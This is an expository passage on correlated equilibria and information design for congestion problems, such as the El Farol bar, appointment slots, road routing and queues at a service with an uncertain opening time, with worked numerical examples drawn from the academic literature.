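Arthur's El Farol bar problem shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 from an evening at the bar if at most 60 people are there, lose 1 if it is more crowded, and get 0 if they stay home. Each week, the adviser draws 60 names and invites only those people.

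Someone who receives an invitation expects 60 people at the bar, including themselves, and gains 1 by going. Someone without an invitation would be the 61st person and would lose 1 by going. Everybody therefore has a clear reason to comply, and the average gain is 0.6, the highest possible.

Without the adviser, people decide separately, each going with the same probability. In equilibrium that probability is about 0.601, so average attendance is almost the same as under the lottery. But the bar is too full on about 47 per cent of nights, and those are the nights when the most people are there to experience the crowding. Since each person must be indifferent between going and staying at home, the average gain is zero.

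A coin that sent fewer people to the bar would do better if everyone obeyed it. If it told each person to go with probability 0.5, the bar would rarely be too full, and the average gain would be about 0.48. But anyone told to stay home would know that the bar almost certainly had room, and would go.

The lottery doesn't beat every equilibrium. If the same 60 people went every week and the other 40 never did, the average gain would also be 0.6, and nobody would have reason to change. The adviser helps by getting a crowd of strangers to one of these outcomes and sharing the good evenings among them.

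The gain from random advice also depends on invited people turning up. Suppose each of them falls ill one time in 20, and everyone knows this. If the adviser still invites 60 people, the bar has room for one more on 95 per cent of nights, so anyone not invited has good reason to go. An adviser who invites a fixed number can give both the invited and the uninvited reason to follow the advice only by inviting 63. The bar is then too full on 38 per cent of nights, and the average gain drops from 0.6 to 0.13. Leaving some places empty would protect against overcrowding, but it would also tempt uninvited people to go.

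### When an empty slot is also bad

A lottery can do better than every equilibrium if some crowding is welcome. Koessler and colleagues give a large-crowd version of El Farol in which staying at home costs 1. Going to the bar costs 2 if it is empty or everyone is there, and nothing if exactly half the crowd is there; the cost changes linearly in between. In the three Wardrop equilibria, nobody, a quarter of the crowd or three-quarters of it goes to the bar, and everyone's cost is 1.

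The adviser can do better by inviting nobody on one-third of nights and a random half of the crowd on the other nights. Invited people know that the bar will be half full, so they go, at a cost of 0. To those not invited, it is equally likely that the adviser invited nobody or invited the other half. Going would cost them 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 1, which is no better than staying home. The social cost falls from 1 to 2/3.

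This works because the bar gets better as the first people arrive, which gives the potential a hump. A clinic queue never improves as people join, but an evening class that needs a minimum attendance does at first, and a night bus that feels unsafe when empty might too.

### Deadlines and queues that carry over

Some crowding problems have no potential of this kind. A potential requires effects between slots to be symmetrical, meaning that an extra user in the early slot must worsen the late slot by as much as an extra user in the late slot worsens the early one. Separate slots meet this condition because both effects are zero.

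A queue that serves people in order of arrival breaks the symmetry, because a traveller can delay only those who leave later. The departure game has this asymmetry and few travellers, so neither theorem limits what a lottery can do there.

The theorem for crowds therefore applies more safely to morning and afternoon appointments than to consecutive quarter-hours on a congested road. It doesn't rule out lotteries for the road, but they may still not work there.

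### How much a small group can gain

With few users, each person's choice noticeably changes the load, and the theorem for crowds is only an approximation. In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz measured how much a lottery can add in such cases. Their "mediation value" is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium, including those in which users randomise independently. A value of 1 means that the lottery adds nothing. The results below assume that each user chooses one slot and that payoffs are never negative and never rise as a slot fills.

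| Setting | Mediation value |
|---|---|
| Two users, any number of slots | Always 1 |
| Three or more users, two or more slots | Can be as large as one likes |
| Any number of users, two slots with straight-line payoffs | At most about 1.618 |
| Identical slots, at least as many users as slots, and each slot's total payoff is a concave function of its load | Always 1 |

The last row covers the example of 100 users and two identical slots, provided that the value of a visit outweighs the longest wait.

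Ashlagi and colleagues didn't find the exact maximum for the third row. Their best example, which reaches 9/8, amounts to three people choosing between a peak and an off-peak slot. The peak is worth 24 to a lone user, 12 each to two users and nothing to three, while the off-peak slot is always worth 8 to each user. The best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 32, for instance when two people choose the peak and one chooses off-peak.

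Their lottery sends two randomly chosen people to the peak half the time and one the other half. The total payoffs are 32 and 40 respectively, for an average of 36. A user told "peak" has a one-third chance of being alone there and an expected payoff of 16, compared with 8 for going off-peak. A user told "off-peak" who goes to the peak anyway has a two-thirds chance of sharing it with one person and a one-third chance of being the third person there, which makes the peak worthless. The expected payoff is 8, the same as for following the advice.

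The gain nearly vanishes if the group is larger. If 300 people face the same choice and each user of the peak reduces its value by 0.12 instead of 12, an ordinary equilibrium with 233 people in the peak has an average payoff of 8.03. No obedient lottery can raise that above 8.10. This agrees with another result from Koessler and colleagues, who show that if the potential is convex, the benefit of correlation tends to zero as every player's weight does. They note that the large gains Ashlagi and colleagues found in games with many players rely on some players keeping a large weight.

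The unlimited gains in the second row occur only when payoffs are very uneven. In one example from the proof, slot A is worth 10,000 to a lone user, 4 each to two users and 3.99 each to three. Slot B is worth 4.01 to a lone user and nothing to anyone who shares it. In the best Nash equilibrium, the users' payoffs total about 12.2.

An adviser can triple that total, to an average of about 37, by usually sending two people to A and one to B, but about once in 400 draws sending one to A and two to B. Someone told "B" will almost always be alone there and would lose 0.02 by switching. That small loss is enough to make them follow the advice, even though on rare days they get nothing and somebody else gets 10,000. Waiting times seldom involve such a large, rare payoff, so the result is poor evidence that a scheduling app could achieve a similar gain.

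Ratios of payoffs also depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in the 9/8 example leaves everyone's incentives and the gain of 4 unchanged, but the ratio drops to about 1.01. For an adviser who wants to cut waiting, the number of minutes saved is more useful than the ratio.

Ashlagi and colleagues also find that the gap between the best lottery and compulsory assignment can grow without limit, even when the slots are identical. In their example with *n* users, a person alone in either slot gets √*n*, two people sharing a slot get 1 each, and anyone in a larger group gets nothing. With 10,000 users, a manager could secure a total of 100 by sending one person to one slot and everyone else to the other. No obedient lottery averages a total of more than 3, because too many people sent to the crowded slot would try the other one instead.

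### Costs that only the adviser knows

All these limits assume that users know each slot's cost at any given load. In the peak example, a user who hears "off-peak" disobeys because the peak is certain to cost less than 1. If the peak were sometimes much worse than usual and only the adviser knew when, users could have reason to follow "off-peak" advice. Koessler and colleagues show that their theorem doesn't extend to this case, even in a large crowd with a convex potential.

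## Advice based on information that users lack

An adviser may know things about tomorrow that users don't, such as how many staff a clinic will have or which lanes roadworks will close. A large crowd can then have reason to follow advice that would fail if everyone knew how long the delay in each slot would be.

The fact that the adviser knows and users don't is called the state. Information design means choosing in advance a rule for what to tell whom in each state, so as to influence choices without force or payment. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, describe the procedure for drivers choosing between roads. For time slots it works like this:

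1. The adviser announces a rule, which sets the share of users who will get each message in each state.
2. The adviser learns the state.
3. The adviser sends the messages in the shares that the rule sets for that state.
4. Each user turns a prior (what they believed about the state beforehand) into a posterior (what they believe after the message). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the chance of getting that message in it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
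5. Each user picks the slot with the lowest expected cost.

Users know the prior and the rule, but they don't see the state or other people's messages. A public signal gives everyone the same message, as a roadside sign does, while only one user sees a private signal, such as a phone notification.

### Good days and bad days

This constructed example uses round numbers. An off-peak slot always costs each user 1. A peak slot costs *x* on a good day and 1 + *x* on a bad day, where *x* is the share of a large crowd that uses that slot. Good and bad days are equally likely, and no queue carries over from one slot to the other.

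An adviser who could force people into slots would send half the crowd to the peak on good days, for an average cost of 0.75, and nobody on bad days, for a cost of 1. The average of the two, 0.875, is the lowest possible social cost.

If the adviser stays silent, users expect the peak to cost *x* + ½. Half of them go there, and both slots cost 1 on average. If the adviser tells everyone the truth, all of them go to the peak on good days and none do on bad days, so everyone's cost is again 1.

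No other public signal does better. Suppose a message leads everyone to believe that the chance of a good day is *q*. The expected cost of the peak is then *x* + (1 − *q*), where *x* is the share of users who go there. If *x* were below *q*, this cost would be less than 1 and more users would join; if *x* were above *q*, it would be more than 1 and some would leave. So *x* equals *q*, and everyone expects a cost of 1. Since this holds for every message, it holds for every public rule, however detailed, vague or random.

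Silence and full disclosure also have the same social cost in a wider class of cases. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) proves this for road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, the state changes only the fixed part of each delay, and every route stays in use under both policies. The last condition matters because public news can be very useful when it reveals room for everybody. If the peak cost only *x*/2 on good days, for example, the whole crowd could use it at a cost of 0.5 each, and announcing good days would lower the social cost from 1 to 0.75, the lowest possible.

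### Sending 70 per cent to the peak on good days and 10 per cent on bad days

In the original example, suppose the adviser privately sends "peak" to a random 70 per cent of users on good days and a random 10 per cent on bad days, and sends "off-peak" to everyone else. If all users comply, the average cost is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79 on good days and 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01 on bad days. The social cost is 0.90.

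Users have no reason to ignore the advice. Over one good day and one bad day, 100 users receive 200 messages. The adviser sends "peak" 80 times, 70 of them on the good day, so a user who receives it puts the chance of a good day at 7/8. The expected cost of the peak is then 7/8 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 1.1 = 0.75, which is lower than the off-peak cost of 1. The adviser sends "off-peak" 120 times, 30 of them on the good day, so a user who receives it puts the chance of a good day at 1/4. The expected cost of the peak is then 1/4 × 0.7 + 3/4 × 1.1 = 1, the same as off-peak, so the user gains nothing by switching.

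Sending some people to the peak on bad days keeps others away, although it looks wasteful. Suppose the adviser tried for the ideal, with half the crowd in the peak on good days and nobody there on bad days. A user told to go off-peak would put the chance of a good day at 1/3. The peak would cost 0.5 on a good day and 1 on a bad day, when it would be empty and no worse than off-peak. Its average cost would therefore be 0.83, so the user would ignore the advice and go to the peak. Sending 10 per cent of the crowd there on bad days raises its cost on those days to 1.1, which penalises users who wrongly guess that the day is good. The bunched departures in the four-traveller lottery deterred people in a similar way.

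Suppose the adviser sends a share *g* of users to the peak on good days and a share *b* on bad days. Users follow advice to go off-peak only when (1 − *g*)² ≤ *b*(1 − *b*). The best rule that meets this condition sends about 65 per cent of users to the peak on good days and 15 per cent on bad days.

| Rule | Peak share, good day (%) | Peak share, bad day (%) | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 50 | 1 |
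| Full disclosure | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Private, round numbers | 70 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Private, best that users obey | 65 | 15 | 0.896 |
| Compulsory assignment | 50 | 0 | 0.875 |

*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) solves a mathematically identical problem, in which firms decide whether to enter a market without knowing whether production costs are high. Its solution covers any probability *r* of a bad day. The best rule sends a share 1 − √*r*/2 of users to the peak on good days and (1 − √*r*)/2 on bad days, and the social cost is 1 − (√*r* − *r*)/2.

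| Chance of a bad day | Peak share, good day (%) | Peak share, bad day (%) | Social cost | Cost with compulsory assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 90 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 25 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 65 | 15 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| 0.81 | 55 | 5 | 0.955 | 0.953 |

When bad days are rare, someone who hears "off-peak" suspects that the day is good. The adviser must then send far more people to the peak than is ideal, even on bad days. The saving shrinks to zero as the chance of a bad day does, which agrees with the known-conditions limit. The saving is largest, at 12.5 per cent, when one day in four is bad.

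Shuffling the names each day gives every user the same expected cost of 0.90 under the 70:10 rule, although on any one day the two groups fare differently. The adviser can do this by dividing the crowd at random into ten equal groups, then sending "peak" to seven of them on a good day and one on a bad day. (Whether such a rule is honest is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

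The 70:10 rule is an example of a Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends correlated equilibrium to an unknown state on which the adviser's suggestions may depend. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced the concept. For a user *i* who hears "*s*", the obedience constraint is now

A system that knows more than its users about conditions such as expected demand can use that information to recommend time slots. Let θ be the conditions, *P*(*θ*) the probability users assign to them beforehand, and *p*(*s*, *x* | *θ*) the probability that the system recommends slot *s* to user *i* and slots *x* to everyone else. Let *c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*, *θ*) be user *i*'s loss, such as waiting time, when everyone uses those slots. If the others follow their recommendations, user *i* can't expect to do better by switching from *s* when Σ *P*(*θ*) · *p*(*s*, *x* | *θ*) · *c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*, *θ*) ≤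 Σ *P*(*θ*) · *p*(*s*, *x* | *θ*) · *c*ᵢ(*t*, *x*, *θ*) for every other slot *t*, where the sums are over *θ* and *x*.

Each sum runs over every state *θ* and every set *x* of suggestions to the other users. *P*(*θ*) is the prior probability of the state, and *p*(*s*, *x* | *θ*) is the probability that the adviser's rule produces those suggestions in that state. The cost *c*ᵢ may depend on the state as well as on where everyone goes. If there is only one possible state, the constraint is the same as the one for ordinary correlated equilibrium.

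Bergemann and Morris showed that an adviser who sends forecasts, maps, probabilities or hints about what other people are hearing cannot achieve a wider range of results than one who only suggests a time. Their theorem, as summarised in *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2022), is that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that users can reach in equilibrium under any information about the state. To find the best achievable result, an adviser therefore need only search among rules that suggest a slot directly and that users obey.

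A rule that users don't obey illustrates the reason. Suppose the adviser in the good-day example sends "peak" to half the crowd on good days and to nobody on bad days. Users who hear "off-peak" start switching to the peak, and they stop when a fifth of them have switched. The peak then holds 60 per cent of the crowd on good days (the 50 per cent who heard "peak", plus a fifth of the rest) and 20 per cent on bad days. The switching stops there because a user who hears "off-peak" now expects a cost of 1 in either slot.

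The adviser could get the same loads by suggesting "peak" to 60 per cent of people on good days and 20 per cent on bad days. Everyone would obey, and the social cost would still be 0.90. The adviser can replace any set of messages in this way, by working out which slot each message leads people to choose and sending them the name of that slot instead. Somebody who hears "peak" knows only that they would have got one of the messages that led to the peak. Since the peak was at least as good as any alternative after each of those messages, it is still at least as good on average. This argument is called the revelation principle, and Ambrogio and colleagues prove a version of it for large crowds on road networks of any shape.

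It also simplifies the adviser's calculation. The adviser only has to choose how many people to send to each slot in each state, subject to the obedience constraints, rather than design messages and solve for the crowd's response to each design. The adviser may still want to vary the loads at random within a state, but Koessler and colleagues show that a limited number of load patterns is always enough, with a limit of ten for two slots and two states. When two slots have straight-line costs and the aim is to lower the social cost, one pattern per state is enough, so random variation could not improve on the 65:15 rule.

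These results assume that users can't learn the state elsewhere. If a user is told "off-peak" but learns from a weather forecast or a live map that today is a good day, they will go at the peak instead, where the cost is 0.7. If everyone checks the map, the outcome is the same as under full disclosure, and the social cost rises back to 1. An app that sends private suggestions but also shows current conditions to all its users may therefore lose the benefit of those suggestions.

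### Why the adviser must commit to the rule

The 70:10 rule works only if the adviser sticks to it after learning the state. If users trust the rule and follow the advice, the adviser could lower the average cost by departing from the rule on either kind of day. Sending 50 per cent to the peak instead of 70 on a good day would lower it from 0.79 to 0.75, and sending nobody on a bad day would lower it from 1.01 to 1. An adviser who cares only about the users' total cost is therefore tempted to break the rule every day.

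If users come to expect this, they stop trusting "off-peak", and some go to the peak anyway. An adviser who is free to adjust then sends "peak" to fewer people, which makes "off-peak" even less informative. In this example, the process settles only when everybody hears "off-peak" every day and half of them ignore it. The message then carries no information, and the social cost is 1, the same as if the adviser said nothing.

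The road studies avoid the problem by assuming that the operator commits to its rule. Cianfanelli and colleagues, for instance, call it a fundamental assumption that users know both the rule and the prior. In practice, an operator might publish the rule and let an auditor compare it with the record of suggestions. Users can't easily check whether the operator follows the rule, because a few weeks of their own suggestions give them little evidence of what share of other users received each suggestion.

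### When private suggestions reach the ideal

In the good-day example, private suggestions achieve most of the possible saving, and in other cases they achieve all of it. Cianfanelli and colleagues give an exact test of when this happens for two roads whose costs rise linearly, and the test also applies to two separate slots.

Let one slot cost *a*₁ times its share of users plus a fixed amount, and let the other cost *a*₂ times its share plus another fixed amount. The state determines *D*, the first fixed amount minus the second. Suppose also that *D* always lies between −2*a*₁ and 2*a*₂, so that the formula for the ideal split never calls for a share below zero or above one. Users will then obey the ideal split if and only if

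variance of *D* ≥ *m*(2*a*₂ − *m*) and variance of *D* ≥ −*m*(2*a*₁ + *m*),

where *m* is the mean of *D*. In the good-day example, *a*₁ is 1, *a*₂ is 0, and *D* is −1 on good days and 0 on bad days. Its mean is −0.5 and its variance is 0.25, but the second condition requires a variance of 0.75. The ideal is out of reach, as the direct calculation showed.

The test shows that uncertainty helps the adviser. If *D* never varied, users would follow the ideal split only in special cases, such as when the two fixed amounts were equal. The more *D* varies, the more users can learn about the day from a suggestion, and the more reason they have to follow it.

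Making bad days slightly worse has a similar effect. If the peak cost 1.25 + *x* on bad days instead of 1 + *x*, the adviser could send half the crowd there on good days and nobody on bad days. A user who heard "off-peak" would expect the peak to cost ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1.25 = 1 and would have no reason to switch. The social cost would be 0.875, the lowest possible. (The variance test doesn't cover this case, because the formula for the ideal split would call for a negative share on bad days.)

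Ambrogio and colleagues give an example in which both options get worse as they fill. The first has a cost of 2 plus its share of users. The second has a cost of 1.8 plus its share, plus or minus an amount *d* depending on the state, with equal probability. The social cost is 2.4 under both silence and full disclosure for every value of *d* they consider, from 0 to 0.8. Private suggestions reach the ideal once *d* is at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the ideal is 2.35, so the best possible advice saves about 2 per cent. Advice that reaches the ideal may bring little benefit, because ordinary choice may already be close to it.

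Two slots with the same expected fixed cost always pass the test, provided that the ideal split keeps both in use in every state. Cianfanelli and colleagues also found that this condition isn't needed if the two fixed costs vary independently and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Users then obey the ideal split however steeply congestion raises the costs.

Koessler and colleagues take another example from work by Das, Kamenica and Mirka, in which the adviser can achieve the ideal by warning only a few people. A roomy slot costs 0 on half of all days and 1 on the other half, when there is a disruption. A backup slot costs ⅓ plus twice its share of users. If the adviser announces disruptions to everybody, a third of users move to the backup slot, which then also costs 1, and the social cost averages 0.5. Saying nothing gives the same average. The ideal is to move only one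 user in six on disrupted days, which lowers the average to 0.47.

Private warnings achieve this. Anyone who gets a warning knows that there is a disruption and prefers the backup slot, where the loss is ⅔, to the roomy one, where it is 1. Anyone who doesn't get one still puts the probability of a disruption at 5/11. They expect a loss of 0.45 in the roomy slot and 0.48 in the backup slot, so they stay in the roomy slot.

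With three or more slots, equal expected costs no longer guarantee that the ideal is achievable. Ambrogio and colleagues show that it still is if the slots' fixed costs are also uncorrelated, but that it can fail if one event affects several slots at once. Suppose each of three slots costs the same fixed amount plus its share of users. Good weather lowers the cost of slot 1 by 0.4 and slot 2 by 0.6, bad weather raises them by the same amounts, and slot 3 is unaffected. The ideal sends about 37 per cent of users to slot 1 in good weather and 30 per cent in bad, so hearing "slot 1" raises the chance of good weather from 50 to 55 per cent. Slot 2 costs 0.1 less than slot 1 in good weather and 0.1 more in bad. A user who hears "slot 1" can therefore expect to gain 0.01 by choosing slot 2 instead, which is enough to break the obedience constraint.

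Drivers may also disobey the ideal suggestions when routes share roads. Ambrogio and colleagues construct a network where this happens even though every route has the same expected fixed cost and the roads are uncorrelated. When conditions on one route are worse, the ideal plan sends fewer people along another. A driver told to take the second route can therefore infer that conditions on the first are probably good, and switches to it. Separate slots don't overlap, but long charging sessions do. A car that needs three hours occupies three hourly slots, much as a route uses several roads, so results for separate slots may not apply to it.

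Private suggestions also don't suit every aim. Koessler and colleagues describe an adviser who wants to limit use of a backup option and for whom the first users are the most expensive. One example would be a clinic that must pay a full team to open an extra session. In their model, the backup slot always has a cost of ⅓, while the main slot has a cost of 0 on good days and 1 on bad days, which are equally likely. If each user receives a private suggestion independently, the best the adviser can do is put half the crowd in the backup slot on every bad day. If the adviser instead issues a public warning on half of the bad days, everyone uses the backup slot on those days and nobody uses it on the others. Average use is 25 per cent in both cases, but with the public warning the clinic pays for an extra session half as often.

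### Users who start from other beliefs

The advice can fail if users do not share the adviser's prior. In the 70:10 example, people who think good and bad days equally likely are indifferent between the two slots when they hear "off-peak". If they instead put the chance of a good day at 0.55, they lower it to about 0.29 on hearing "off-peak", rather than the intended 0.25. They then expect the peak to cost 0.984, less than off-peak, so they disobey.

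Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study this problem for parallel roads where each road's cost is a straight-line function of its traffic. They call a rule robustly obedient if users would follow it under every prior within a set distance of the adviser's own. Users can then hold different priors within that distance, and each still has reason to comply. A rule's robustness radius is the largest distance at which it remains robustly obedient.

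For the 70:10 rule that radius is zero, since any extra optimism about good days breaks it. Hu and Ferguson give a similar example, in which an adviser can only recommend one road. Drivers obey if they think the state that favours that road has at least a one-in-three chance. The adviser's prior is exactly one in three, so drivers who think that state even slightly less likely than the adviser does will not obey.

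In the 70:10 example, though, disobedience does little damage. If everybody believes the chance of a good day is 0.55, people told "off-peak" switch to the peak only until it stops being attractive, after about 2 per cent of them have moved. If the true chance is still 0.5, the social cost rises from 0.900 to about 0.903. A broken obedience constraint means that some users will deviate, but finding out how many takes a separate calculation.

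An adviser who wants full obedience can get it by giving up some efficiency. Sending 68 per cent of users to the peak on good days and 15 per cent on bad days has a social cost of 0.902, and users obey if their prior probability of a good day is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.55. The table gives the rules with the lowest social cost in this example for wider ranges of priors, with the true chance of a good day still one-half.

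| Users' prior chance of a good day | Peak share, good day (%) | Peak share, bad day (%) | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 15 | 0.896 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 79 | 16 | 0.929 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 89 | 14 | 0.959 |

Hu and Ferguson prove that the lowest achievable cost never falls as the adviser demands more robustness. They also identify a rule that users obey whatever their prior, in which the adviser suggests the split that fully informed users would choose in each state. In the good-day example, this means sending everyone to the peak on good days and nobody on bad days. The rule is perfectly robust because it has the same effect as full disclosure, but for the same reason it does not reduce the cost.

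That fallback isn't always available. Hu and Ferguson ran simulations with five roads and five states, in which the adviser could choose from only six traffic patterns. The best rule performed worse as they widened the range of priors, and in some of the simulated networks, once the range was wide enough, no rule could keep drivers willing to follow the advice. An adviser with few load patterns to choose from, such as a clinic that can only move people in large blocks, could face the same problem.

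### Users who settle on a different equilibrium

The obedience constraint guarantees only that complying is a user's best choice if everyone else complies. There may be another equilibrium in which many people ignore the suggestions. To be sure of the intended outcome, an adviser needs full implementation, which means that every equilibrium under the rule leads to that outcome.

The 70:10 rule has this property. Suppose everyone ignored it and half the crowd went to the peak each day. A user who heard "peak" would still know that the day was probably good, and would expect a peak cost of ⅞ × 0.5 + ⅛ × 1.5 = 0.625. A user who heard "off-peak" would expect a peak cost of ¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 1.5 = 1.25. Both would gain by following their suggestion, so ignoring the adviser isn't an equilibrium. Doing the opposite isn't one either, because the peak would then hold 30 per cent of users on good days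 and 90 per cent on bad days. A user who heard "peak" would expect a peak cost of 0.5 and would follow the suggestion.

Koessler and colleagues prove in general that every rule leads to exactly one set of equilibrium loads if the potential in each state is strictly convex, like a bowl without a flat part. This condition holds for separate slots that all get worse as they fill. If users have reason to obey the rule, those loads are the ones the adviser intended.

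The proof treats people who receive different messages as separate populations in one larger game. The potential of that game is the average of the potentials in the different states, so it is also convex, and its equilibria are at its minimum. If the potential is strictly convex, only one set of loads minimises it.

To carry out a rule exactly, the adviser must divide the crowd into equal groups, such as the ten groups for the 70:10 rule. The best rule in the good-day example involves the square root of ½, so no number of equal groups matches it exactly, but the adviser can get as close as it likes by using more groups. If the potential has a flat part, the loads may differ between equilibria but the social cost doesn't. This weaker guarantee covers overlapping options, such as charging sessions of several hours, as long as no hour gets better as more cars use it.

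A plain suggested time is enough for full implementation here, whereas other kinds of games usually need complicated messages, often with infinitely many possible versions. But the theorem applies to crowds in which no single user affects the load, so an adviser with a few dozen users can rely on it less.

It also fails when some crowding is welcome. In the large-crowd version of the El Farol bar, inviting half the crowd on two nights out of three lowers the social cost from 1 to 2/3 if everyone complies. But everyone could also ignore the invitations and go with a probability of one-quarter each night. The bar would then be as good as staying at home, so nobody would gain by paying attention to the adviser, and the social cost would stay at 1. In the good-day example, a suggestion helps even a user who thinks nobody else is listening, because it contains information about the day. An invitation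 to the bar contains no such information, so it is useful only if other people act on theirs.

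## Advising people when to join a queue

Models with separate time slots leave out queues that carry over from one moment to the next. Models of such queues usually treat time as continuous, so the adviser suggests a moment to join rather than one of a few slots. An adviser who knows more than the users can still shorten the wait this way, but it is hard to do much better than telling everyone the truth.

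### The bottleneck model

The economist William Vickrey proposed the standard model of a rush-hour queue in 1969. Commuters all pass a point that lets them through at a fixed rate, and each weighs time in the queue against getting to work too early or too late. Small (2015), in *The Bottleneck Model*, explains that in equilibrium those who arrive nearest their preferred time wait longest, which is why others accept a worse time. In the simplest version, exactly half of the total cost comes from queuing and half from inconvenient arrival times. A toll that varies over the morning can remove the queue without changing when people get to work, because the toll discourages travel at the best times as the queue did. Advice adds no such deterrent, so if it removed the queue, people would have reason to move to the best times and the queue would return.

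The model has some experimental support. *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* reports two laboratory studies in which participants chose departure times, with more information about past departures in some treatments. Their travel costs were close to the model's predictions.

### An opening time that only the adviser knows

Heydaribeni and Savla (2021), in *Information Design for a Non-atomic Service Scheduling Game*, apply information design to a large crowd queuing for a service that opens at a random time *τ*. The adviser knows *τ*, but users know only how likely each opening time is. Users dislike both waiting and reaching the counter long after opening. One of the paper's examples is a food distribution centre, where the food gets worse as the day goes on.

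Suppose the centre serves a share *μ* of the crowd per hour once it opens, and let *q*(*t*) be the share already in the queue at time *t*. A user who joins at *t* has a cost of

*q*(*t*)/*μ* + *c*(*τ* − *t*)⁺ + (1 − *c*)(*t* − *τ*)⁺,

where ⁺ means that a negative amount counts as zero. The weight *c*, between 0 and 1, is the cost of an hour's waiting, and 1 − *c* is the cost of each hour between opening and reaching the counter. Time spent behind other people counts in full because it adds to both. Waiting for the doors to open counts only at the rate *c*, since it doesn't make the service any later.

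Take *μ* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, so that the centre needs two hours to serve everybody and users mind both kinds of delay equally. If the adviser announces a 9:00 opening, the equilibrium is for people to join at a steady 25 per cent of the crowd per hour from 7:00 to 11:00. Everyone then has a cost of 1:

| Joins at | Reaches the counter at | Wait (hours) | Delay after opening (hours) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
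| 7:00 | 9:00 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9:00 | 10:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11:00 | 11:00 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In general, people join at a rate of *μc*, from (1 − *c*)/(*μc*) before opening until 1/*μ* after it. Each person's cost is (1 − *c*)/*μ*, and half of the total cost comes from waiting, as in the bottleneck model.

People do much worse if the centre announces nothing. Heydaribeni and Savla solve the case in which the opening time has an exponential distribution, so the chance of opening in the next minute stays the same however long people have waited. Suppose the centre can't open before 9:00 and opens two hours after that on average. By their formula, people start joining at about 7:37. They join at a steady rate of 25 per cent of the total per hour until 10:23, then more slowly until the last person joins at 12:23. Each person's expected penalty is 1.69, which an announcement would reduce by about 40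 per cent.

### Why a queue-free schedule fails

An adviser who could force people to comply could lower the average cost further, to 0.5, by having half the crowd join each hour from 9:00 to 11:00, so that nobody waits. No schedule can lower the cost further, because the centre can't serve people any faster. People would reach the counter at the same times as they would after an announcement, so nobody would be worse off.

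They would still have reason to disobey. Here the obedience constraint for a user told to join at *t* is

E[cost of joining at *t* | told *t*] ≤ E[cost of joining at *s* | told *t*] for every other time *s*,

where E[ … | told *t*] is the average given what the suggestion reveals about the opening time and about when others will join. A rule that satisfies it for everyone is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

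Suppose users consider every opening time over a long period equally likely, and the adviser uses the queue-free schedule. A user told to come at 11:00 can infer that the centre will open between 9:00 and 11:00. On average it will have been open for an hour by 11:00, so complying has an expected cost of 0.5. If the user goes at 10:00, the centre is equally likely to be open or closed. If it is open, the user walks straight in, on average half an hour after opening. If it is closed, the user waits half an hour on average and is first at the counter. The expected cost is 0.25 in both cases, half the cost of complying.

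Anyone following the queue-free schedule could gain by going earlier, so an obedient schedule must remove that gain. When there is always a queue from opening until the last person has joined, someone who joins a minute later lets in ahead of them the share *m* of the crowd that joins during that minute. With *μ* also measured per minute, this delays their turn by *m*/*μ* minutes, at a full cost of 1 per minute, but shortens their wait by the minute they stayed away, which is worth *c*. The two effects cancel when *m* = *μc*. A user told to join at *t* must therefore expect others to be joining at an average rate of *μc* at that moment, which is 25 per cent of the crowd per hour in the example. Under the queue-free schedule, others join at 50 per cent per hour, so the user would do better by going earlier.

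### When announcing the opening time is best

Heydaribeni and Savla proved two theorems about when an obedient rule can only reproduce the result of an announcement. Both assume that the adviser keeps all arrivals for a given opening time within a window, and that this window starts and ends later if the centre opens later. They also assume that the window is no longer than 1/(*μc*), which is four hours in the example. People keep joining for the same length of time after an announcement.

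- The first theorem requires *c* to be at most 0.5, so that users mind waiting no more than they mind a late turn. It also assumes that people never join faster than the centre can serve them.
- The second holds for any *c*, but assumes that the centre works at full capacity until the last person has joined.

The second result holds because arrivals within a short window are too concentrated. The rate at which others are joining when a user joins, averaged over all users, must be 25 per cent of the crowd per hour. If everyone joins within four hours, that average is at least 25 per cent, because any bunching puts more users in the busy periods than in the quiet ones. It equals 25 per cent only if people join evenly over the full four hours, as they do after an announcement. Random variation between schedules doesn't help, because it also makes users more likely to join during busy periods.

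An adviser who wants shorter waits than the announcement produces must therefore let arrivals spread over more than four hours for at least some opening times. A longer spread on one kind of day can make a shorter one possible on another.

Heydaribeni and Savla looked for such rules numerically. They divided time into steps and used seven equally likely opening times, half a unit apart, with *μ* = 0.5 and *c* at either 0.5 or 0.8. With the window limited to 1/(*μc*), the best rule was the announcement, as the second theorem predicts. When they made the window 0.75 units longer, the best rule used a different, non-random arrival pattern for each opening time. Early openings then had lower costs than under an announcement when *c* was 0.5. People would not have followed the patterns for early openings if they had known the opening time, and the adviser made up for this with higher-cost patterns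 for late openings. The paper plots the patterns but gives no number for the overall saving.

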